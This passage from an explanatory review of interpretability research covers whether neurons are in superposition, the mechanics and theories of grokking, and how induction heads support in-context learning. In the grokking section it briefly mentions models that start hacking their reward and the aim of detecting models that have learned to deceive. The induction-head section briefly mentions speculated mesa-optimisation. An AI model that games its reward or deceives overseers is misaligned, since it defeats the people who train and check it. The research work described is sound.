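In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the car circuit, rejected its original interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata writes that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing the car feature there for later use. The team presented no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata has never seen another or heard of anyone publishing one.

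InceptionV1 had also seemed to be evidence of superposition because almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to researchers. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes this to weak tools and to design problems that made the late layers overflow. Engineers have since changed the design of such networks to help the deeper layers learn. In a network with these changes but the same size and training data as InceptionV1, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

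Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly readable. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one had a separate neuron for each kind. This is the most telling of the vision results, because superposition should be strongest in a network that is short of neurons, and unrelated things should end up on the same neuron. The result depends on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as readable.

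For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The figures are for "poles" rather than neurons. In recent models a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be negative as well as positive, and each sign is a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Counting by pole raises the share with one job, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

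In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, though the new tools also make mistakes. For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and also seemed to respond in unrelated contexts, but in many of those the next word was "boat". The tool used in the audits missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

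Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. During training, a neuron starts with one meaning and gains others, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The finished neuron's triggers would look unrelated to anyone who had not seen these small steps. On this account, a neuron's triggers are connected by how it learned them, whereas under superposition they are grouped almost arbitrarily, sharing a neuron only because they seldom interfere with each other.

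Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The 90% figure changes with the cutoff for weak activations and with what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. Sympathetic readers can also see connections too easily, because they can link most pairs of topics by a short chain. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the strongest examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. Experiments that intervene on neurons or predict their behaviour are therefore better evidence than reading examples.

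### Ablating and describing neurons

Goodfire published such experiments in November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

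This partly addresses the low scores of 2023, which took weak activations into account. If those activations contribute little to the model's performance, it may not matter that they look messy. But whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on the measure. In early scaling laws for language models, loss was roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, training with a little over half the compute would raise the loss by about 2.9%.

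Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested how well the descriptions predicted the neuron's activations. In a fairly easy test, a judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token and use them in place of the real ones. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that any such replacement could repair. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the others. But some were truly polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rarer function for tornadoes.

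All of the sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. These are the results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
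|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that a model needs fell as models got larger in every family, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

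inneratom-ai also recalculated the original figure. Goodfire had left untouched a "shared expert" that processes every token. Including it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons compete in one ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of the neurons came from the way the router sorts tokens. The researchers have not yet tested this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

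Despite the post's title, these measurements do not test whether each neuron has one meaning, though a labelling study is planned to do that. A larger model may simply use more concepts at once. The measurements do suggest that a complete neuron-by-neuron account of one prediction gets longer as models grow. Sparse activity also does not rule out polysemantic neurons, as the models with one active neuron at a time had already shown.

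### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked at the outputs of neurons as well as their inputs. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. If MLP neurons were in superposition, we would expect many of these vectors to be mixtures of unrelated concepts, with other neurons cancelling the unwanted parts. The study found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

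One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model's output toward "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it has a single effect on the output.

This bears more directly on superposition among neurons than the sparsity results do, although a method for reading vectors can only count the concepts it detects. Shone and Dunlap also moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A model can therefore spread a fact over many neurons and still leave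 it readable.

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. Autoencoder features had also done worse than trained classifiers, and they require a second network, which neurons do not.

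All these experiments used open models. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to those companies' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably carries over.

### More neurons than dimensions

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the residual stream would be crowded. In the one-layer transformer of 2023, 512 neurons write to a stream of 128 dimensions. By the Welch bound, at least two of their output directions must have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.077 or more. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a stream a few thousand dimensions wide. Overlap alone isn't superposition, because later layers must also be able to tell the features apart. But it's hard to see how such a model could keep them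 all separate.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained transformer near its full capacity to use superposition in the residual stream, storing extra features in nearly perpendicular directions, but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's trained weights into components. VPD found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition would suggest more.

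Much of the evidence fits this view. Liu and colleagues' scaling result relied on the model's final matrix, which reads from the residual stream, and the large dictionaries of 2024 also decomposed the stream. The 1% figure from Shone and Dunlap counts against superposition in the neurons. The main difficulty is Bricken and colleagues' finding that a one-layer transformer had a Hebrew feature but no Hebrew neuron. That model had only 512 neurons and may have been unusually short of space, but Linsefors's claim is about exactly such models.

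If Linsefors is right, readable neurons will not be enough to make a network's weights readable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still treats neurons as polysemantic, but the problem it studies would remain even with a perfect list of features. Features in different layers influence one another through the residual stream. If their directions overlap there, the weights imply a connection between them, even when it is useless or harmful to the model. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together.

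This discussion assumes that a feature is a direction and that a longer vector means more of the same feature. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but steered towards an unrelated one when added together. These experiments are a reason to be careful about treating directions as concepts, but they do not show that features in ordinary activations behave this way, because vectors optimised for this purpose may be unlike anything the model produces by itself.

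### Computing with too few neurons

Storing features is easier than computing new ones, but in theory a layer can still save many neurons by computing in superposition. For m sparse features, a layer with about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, can determine approximately whether both features in each pair are present. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and m^(2/3) is only 100. Shi and colleagues describe a limit for certain families of logical tasks, where a network that can compute every task must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

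It is less clear that training finds such solutions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute absolute values for more features than it had neurons. A later toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's advantage to unintended mixing of the inputs by a noisy residual stream, which in effect changed the answers the network had to learn. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

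For full-sized language models, the evidence is mostly indirect. Being able to read the result of a computation from a layer's activations does not show that later layers use the result, or that the layer computed it in superposition. Noise is another obstacle, because each layer that computes with overlapping features passes some interference on to the next. Theoretical constructions for deep networks add layers to correct these errors, but Linsefors doubts that the correction would justify the extra layers in a real transformer.

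## Grokking: why a network can generalise long after it has memorised

Researchers can rarely say exactly what a trained network computes, but they can for a small transformer that adds two numbers. Their analysis of that network also explained much of grokking, the late jump in performance on unseen data.

### Filling in a table

Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in mathematical tables, and named the effect grokking. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could only learn how the numbers relate from the equations it was trained on.

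The network was trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed almost no sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to master it. Grokking was typical when there was barely enough training data. On a table of ways to reorder five objects, the median time to generalise rose by 40 to 50% for each percentage point of the table removed from training, when training used about 25 to 30% of the entries. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose together.

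Networks with enough parameters to memorise their training data often generalise anyway. Power and colleagues proposed the tables as a way to study why with little compute, and did not mention safety. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) point out in *To Grok Grokking* that Blanc and others had already noted delayed generalisation in simpler models in 2020.

Nanda and colleagues had a safety reason for explaining grokking. They cite earlier work in which making a model as little as 30% larger could lead it to start hacking its reward, and they wanted to predict such changes. They proposed looking for progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and are causally linked to it. Grokking let them study a sudden change in a network small enough to reverse-engineer. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Nanda called the work "really fun" and described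 the larger aim of telling whether a capable system is really aligned or has learned to deceive.

### Addition as rotation

The main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It added numbers modulo 113 and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda studied the weights for a week and a half before working out how the network did the addition.

The network places each number on a circle. With p for the modulus, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the wrap-around happens by itself. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, here with w = 2πk/p:

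cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

The multiplications are the hard part, and the attention heads and MLP neurons carry them out. The final matrices then give every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score is 1 for the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns, and lower for every other answer.

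For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With k = 1, the number 5 is at about 257 degrees and 4 is at about 206. These angles add up to about 463 degrees, or 103 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 2. The scores for three frequencies follow.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
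| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores only 0.38 more than 1 and 3. Different answers come second at the other frequencies, so when the scores are added up, 2 leads by 3.5. Modulo 113, the lead from a single frequency is much smaller, at 0.0015. The main network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next-highest answers about 2.6.

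### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first checked whether the parts of the network had the structure the explanation requires. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores depended almost entirely on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency.

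Their ablations are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27 nats, which is worse than the 4.73 nats from giving all 113 answers the same probability. The network therefore depends on this mechanism, and the rest contributes almost nothing to its performance. Networks trained with weight decay on other moduli and amounts of data used versions of the same method, with different frequencies, whenever they generalised.

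However, this is not the only way a network can learn to add. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and others described a "pizza" algorithm, which they contrasted with the "clock" algorithm above. A pizza network averages the points for a and b instead of combining their angles by multiplication. The midpoint still reveals the sum, but it lies close to the centre of the circle when a and b are nearly opposite, so the score becomes

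|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the extra factor is 0.90, but for 5 + 1 it is only 0.22, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. Two networks can thus give the same answers by different methods, and a researcher who has analysed one cannot assume that the next works the same way.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, they defined two progress measures to look for traces of it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only the key frequencies, so it shows how well the rotation method would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network could do on that data without rotation.

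For about the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), excluded loss fell along with training loss because the network was memorising without using the key frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network replaced memorised answers with the rotation method. In the cleanup phase, until about epoch 14,000, weight decay removed most of the remaining memorisation and test loss suddenly dropped.

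The rotation circuit had therefore formed long before the network did well on unseen pairs. Nanda's explanation is that noise from the memorised part drowned out the right answers on those pairs. The phases overlap somewhat, because restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup.

The measures have two larger weaknesses as a warning system, both of which Nanda conceded on AXRP. They can be defined only once researchers understand the finished circuit, and they don't include a threshold at which test performance will jump. Nanda had also tried a rough forecast, which at epoch 8,000 predicted grokking at about epoch 11,000. The network grokked at about epoch 10,500, but the method worked only when it used data from the whole run, including epochs after the forecast.

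### Why weight decay favours the general solution

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why a network stops using a method that already fits its training data, which the three phases do not explain. Even a network that gets every training example right can lower its loss by giving the right answers higher probability, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit is more efficient if it produces higher scores for the right answers from weights of the same overall size. If the general circuit is more efficient, strengthening it and weakening the memorising one can both lower the loss and shrink the weights.

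Generalisation is delayed only if the general circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two ready-made answer tables, one general and one memorised, whose strengths changed during training. The simulation grokked when the general table was more efficient but strengthened more slowly. When both tables strengthened equally fast, test loss fell immediately, and when the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell.

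The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient, because a general rule needs the same total weight however many examples it covers, while memorising needs more with each new example. Suppose the general circuit needs 600 units of weight and memorising needs half a unit per example. Memorising then needs less weight only when there are fewer than 1,200 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. To test the idea, they trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that they relied almost entirely on rotation. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the others did not.

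The theory also predicted that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number. Varma and colleagues found this effect, which nobody had reported before, and named it "ungrokking". Test accuracy at the end of training fell from near perfect to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the strength of weight decay made almost no difference, also as predicted. Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning something new, but here the researchers only removed examples.

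Near the critical size, the theory allowed a mixture of both circuits but didn't require one. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with intermediate test accuracy. Ungrokking is better evidence for the theory, because failing to find it would have cast serious doubt on the theory.

The theory treats the two circuits as separate parts whose scores add up, though in the network itself they share many weights. On AXRP (2024), Varma called this assumption "completely unrealistic" but said it still gave good predictions. It is also an open question why the network learns the general circuit more slowly. Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris suggested that this circuit has several parts that help only in combination, so each part improves slowly until the others exist. By contrast, a network can memorise its answers one at a time.

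### Grokking without weight decay

The million-step run that made grokking famous used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, and suggest that gradient descent may slightly favour efficient circuits. But Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with some form of regularisation, a technique that discourages complicated solutions. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. Rounding errors may partly explain the conflict, since Xu and colleagues cite work by Prieto and others that attributes the failure to grok without regularisation to them.

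Several theorists instead describe grokking as a change from lazy to feature learning. In the lazy phase, the weights stay close to their starting values and the network in effect uses a fixed set of features, which can be enough to memorise the training data. Later, the weights move far enough for the network to learn features that suit the task, and it generalises. This is compatible with the circuit account, since the sines and cosines used for modular addition could be those new features. But according to Xu and colleagues, earlier theorems about this change did not prove the whole sequence, in which the network fits the training data early, fails to generalise for a long time and eventually succeeds.

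The size of the starting weights matters too. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) used a theory based on weight size to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues read this as support for their own view. Very large starting weights let a network memorise quickly, and weight decay then takes a long time to shrink them enough for the network to generalise.

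### Theories of the delay in 2026

Grokking can occur without a neural network. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression and other classical methods. Xu and colleagues have since proved that it occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay.

A model with two weights illustrates the delay. Both correct values are zero, both weights start at 1, and the training data depend only on the first. The step size η is 0.1 and the weight decay λ is 0.01. Training loss and weight decay together shrink the first weight by about 10% per step, so it falls below 0.01 after 44 steps. Only weight decay acts on the second weight, which shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes about 4,600 steps to fall that far. In between, the model fits its training data but fails on new data that involve the second weight. Reducing λ to 0.001 raises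 the 4,600 steps to about 46,000. The theorem covers any target that the model can represent, given enough data and features, and shows that a small enough λ can make the delay arbitrarily long.

This model has no memorising circuit, and the delay comes from random starting weights that fitting the training data never corrects. It reproduces something like the cleanup phase without any circuit formation. The proof therefore shows that grokking can happen without competing circuits, but does not explain how a transformer learns rotation.

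Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, apply similar reasoning to transformers. They keep the two competing solutions and ask how long weight decay takes to move the network from one to the other:

delay ∝ (1/ηλ) · log(V_mem / V_post)

Here V_mem is the sum of squared weights when the network has just memorised, and V_post is the sum after it has grokked. The 1/ηλ term is for plain gradient descent, and the optimiser mainly used in the experiments can be somewhat faster. Across 293 runs, the delay varied roughly as predicted with step size, weight decay and the ratio of the two sums. Forecasts made at the moment of memorisation were wrong by 35% on average.

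The law is better at predicting how the delay changes than how long it is. In these experiments the ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5, which gives a delay of about 2,000 to 3,400 steps for ηλ = 0.001 if the hidden constant is 1. Nanda and colleagues' network, trained with the same ηλ, took about 8,000 steps to go from memorisation to cleanup. The formula would match that only with a ratio of about 3,000 or a larger constant. It also predicts an endless delay without weight decay, so it cannot explain networks that grok without it.

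Model size affects the other half of the competition, the speed of memorising. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers take to memorise random answers and, separately, to generalise on modular division. Their models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising half the division table modulo 113 should take about 55,000 parameters. If f is the fraction of a model's capacity that the data would fill, then

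epochs to memorise ≈ 12.1 · e^(11.1f)

A model takes about 37 epochs to memorise data that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise data that fill half of it. Smaller models can therefore generalise before they have had time to memorise, even if they have enough capacity to do so. As models grow, memorising speeds up more than generalising does, and consistent grokking begins near the size at which the two take equally long. Song and Ye also predicted that no size of model would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. They explain the outcome of the competition between memorising and generalising by speed, whereas Varma and colleagues emphasised efficiency.

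Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, present the most serious challenge to efficiency as a general explanation. In their October analysis, each example has a label of +1 or −1, one informative feature equal to the label times a small number ε, and several hundred random features. The model computes

f(x) = u · v · x₁ + w · z

where x₁ is the informative feature, z is the list of random ones, and u, v and w are weights. The random features happen to match many of the training labels, and w exploits this quickly. The product u · v grows over a time proportional to 1/ε, so a weak signal produces a long delay even without weight decay.

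Weight decay can also prevent grokking here, because the general solution needs larger weights than memorising does. If ε is 0.01, full use of the informative feature requires u · v = 100. This adds at least 200 to the sum of squared weights (when u = v = 10), so weight decay strongly discourages it. With 400 examples and 360 random features, λ = 0.001 was enough to stop the model from ever reaching 95% test accuracy.

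Circuit efficiency remains the best-tested explanation for modular addition with weight decay, because it predicted ungrokking before anyone had observed it, but it is too narrow to explain all grokking. The newer theories differ from each other, but in each of them a model can fit its training data faster than it can acquire, or uncover, what it needs for new data.

### From small tables to large models

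Varma and colleagues attribute the sharp jump in test accuracy on modular addition to there being no solution between the memorising and general ones. A language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Many small improvements at different times could then look like steady progress.

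Repeating data also matters. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on five-digit addition. When it saw new sums at every step, its training and test loss fell together, though it still learned parts of the skill abruptly. When they limited it to 700 sums, it grokked. Grokking should therefore be more likely when a model repeats a small dataset many times than when it reads mostly new text. Xu and colleagues list three studies that report grokking in large language models, and also cite Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), who argue that such effects may appear only in very specific situations.

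In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) tested whether relationships found in tiny networks hold in larger ones, by training transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on tables small enough to check every entry. At every size, networks grokked later or less often when the same symbol stood for different values in the first and second positions. Every run grokked without a mismatch, but with a moderate one, 7 of 12 runs grokked at the smallest size, 2 of 12 at the middle size and none at the largest. A supposed rule that an intermediate amount of weight decay works best did not hold even at the smallest size once Ootani trained the networks from scratch.

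Ootani also reports that changing only the computer's rounding behaviour can alter whether a network groks in 16 to 19% of runs, so conclusions from a few runs are unsafe. The experiment enlarged the models but not the tasks, and provides little evidence about natural language. The evidence for progress measures is similarly limited. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still identified grokking, a controlled setting, as where researchers have demonstrated these measures most completely.

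## Induction heads: the attention circuit that continues repeated patterns

Language models go through at least one sudden change in training that researchers can connect to a circuit. Early in training, they become much better at using the preceding text, and attention heads that continue repeated patterns form at the same time. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions from information in its prompt.

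Olsson and colleagues had safety reasons for studying in-context learning. It allows a model's behaviour to change after training has ended, which makes that behaviour harder to predict. Safety researchers had also speculated that a model might run its own optimisation process while processing a prompt, known as mesa-optimisation, and in-context learning was an obvious way for this to happen. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of mesa-optimisation in their models.

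### What one attention layer can do

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues identified the circuit in an earlier paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They simplified the transformer by leaving out the MLP layers, and treated each attention head as two separate parts, one that determines which tokens the head attends to and one that determines how those tokens affect the prediction.

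In a one-layer model, each head amounts to a large table of three-token rules, such as "if 'keep' came earlier and the current token is 'in', make 'mind' more likely". Because the two parts are separate, a head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also wrongly raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, making earlier tokens more likely to appear again in places where the training data made them plausible. But such a head can't identify which token followed the current one earlier in the text.

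If the repeated pattern continues, the next token should be B after "A B C D A" and D after "C B A D A". In a single layer, the score that a head gives to position 2 depends only on the current token, the token at position 2, and their positions. These are the same in both texts, so the score is too, even though B follows A only in the first. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites theoretical work in which a one-layer model can do this task only if it is exponentially wider than a two-layer model.

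### Two heads in sequence

In a two-layer model, the first layer can add information about the preceding token to each position before the second layer computes its keys. Here is the circuit at the last token of "A B C D A", with made-up scores.

| Position | Token | What the first-layer head adds | Score from the second-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 |
| 2 | B | "comes after A" | 6 |
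| 3 | C | "comes after B" | 0 |
| 4 | D | "comes after C" | 0 |
| 5 | A | "comes after D" | 0 |

The first-layer head, called a previous-token head, copies the identity of each token into the residual stream of the next position. The second-layer head is the induction head. Its query at position 5 represents the current token, A, and each of its keys represents the token before that key's position. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, which represents the earlier A. With a score of 6 there and 0 at the other four positions, position 2 gets about 99% of the attention weight.

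The head's value carries the token at position 2, which is B, so the head raises the score for B as the next token. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary started with equal scores, adding 12 to the score for B would raise its probability from 0.002% to about 76%.

Because the match works for any A and B, the circuit should also continue patterns that never occur in ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right places. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research later reported a stricter test on two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with an exact "look one token back" rule recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating the head. The simple description was less complete for the induction head, where a simple matching rule recovered about 65% and also matching on the two preceding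 tokens recovered another 10%.

The circuit works differently in some models. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head retrieves the position of the previous A and a later head attends to the position right after it.

### The induction score

To find induction heads, researchers give a model N random tokens followed by the same N tokens again. They then measure how much attention each head pays to the token that should come next. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the induction score as

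I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1 of a(i, i − N + 1)

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. With N = 4, an induction head should attend from position 5 to position 2, from 6 to 3, and from 7 to 4. If those weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would score only about 0.014 with N = 50. The tokens are random so that a head can't get a high score just from knowing which words usually go together.

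The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head only if it also raises the probability of the token it attends to.

### A sudden change early in training

Chris Olah first noticed a bump in the training loss of a two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues looked for the same change in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early in it. Later researchers call this the token-loss difference:

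token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was below 0.15 nats until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. The final value was nearly the same in tiny models and large ones. Large models predicted better at every position, but gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens of the text.

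Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never formed them and never showed much in-context learning. As one would expect from a circuit that continues patterns, the change made a model much better at predicting the repeated name "The Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. It also made the model worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

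However, anything else that formed at the same time could also have caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues thought the most likely alternative was other heads that build on earlier heads, since larger models have room for more of them.

They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Each head could mix the key at every position with the key before it:

new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

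The head learns s, a number between 0 and 1. The key at B now contains part of the key at A, so one layer can do the matching. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Shifted keys are enough to produce the improvement, but larger models may also use other mechanisms, especially later in training.

The strongest evidence came from ablations. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, the ablations showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their larger models because of the cost.

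| Argument | Kind of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | All sizes, up to 13 billion parameters |
| Shifting the keys changes when in-context learning appears | Causal | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | One to six layers |
| The weights implement the circuit | Mechanistic | Two layers, no MLPs |
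| Some induction heads do more than copy | Selected examples | 13 billion parameters |
| Large models resemble small ones in these measurements | Analogy | Small models to 13 billion parameters |

The selected examples show how a copying circuit might support more abstract skills. One head in the largest model attended to the matching word in another language while the model translated. In text whose lines followed a few templates, such as a month and an animal or a colour and an animal, another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template. Both heads also passed the random-token test. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads match tokens with similar meanings as well as identical ones, but they could not show this from the weights.

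### When induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues later found that the timing depends on how much text a model sees at each training step. They fitted the number of training tokens at which the heads begin to form as

tokens = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Text with more repeated word pairs produced stronger induction heads, and with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer none formed.

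The formula does not fit the original study well. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per batch. For those settings, the formula predicts the change at about 0.4 billion tokens, but it happened at about 2.5 billion. The sequences were four times as long as the longest ones Aoyama and colleagues used. The learning rate also kept rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the change.

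A model that starts with this circuit needs much less early training, but the advantage fades. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compared models that had some earlier training on text with models that started from random weights. After 10 million words of further training, the models with earlier training had 45% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Grafting only the induction circuit into a random model gave about 80% of the full benefit at 30 million words. By 300 million words, the full benefit had shrunk to 1%.

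### Function vector heads

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". A head that only copies tokens can't supply this answer, because "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt.

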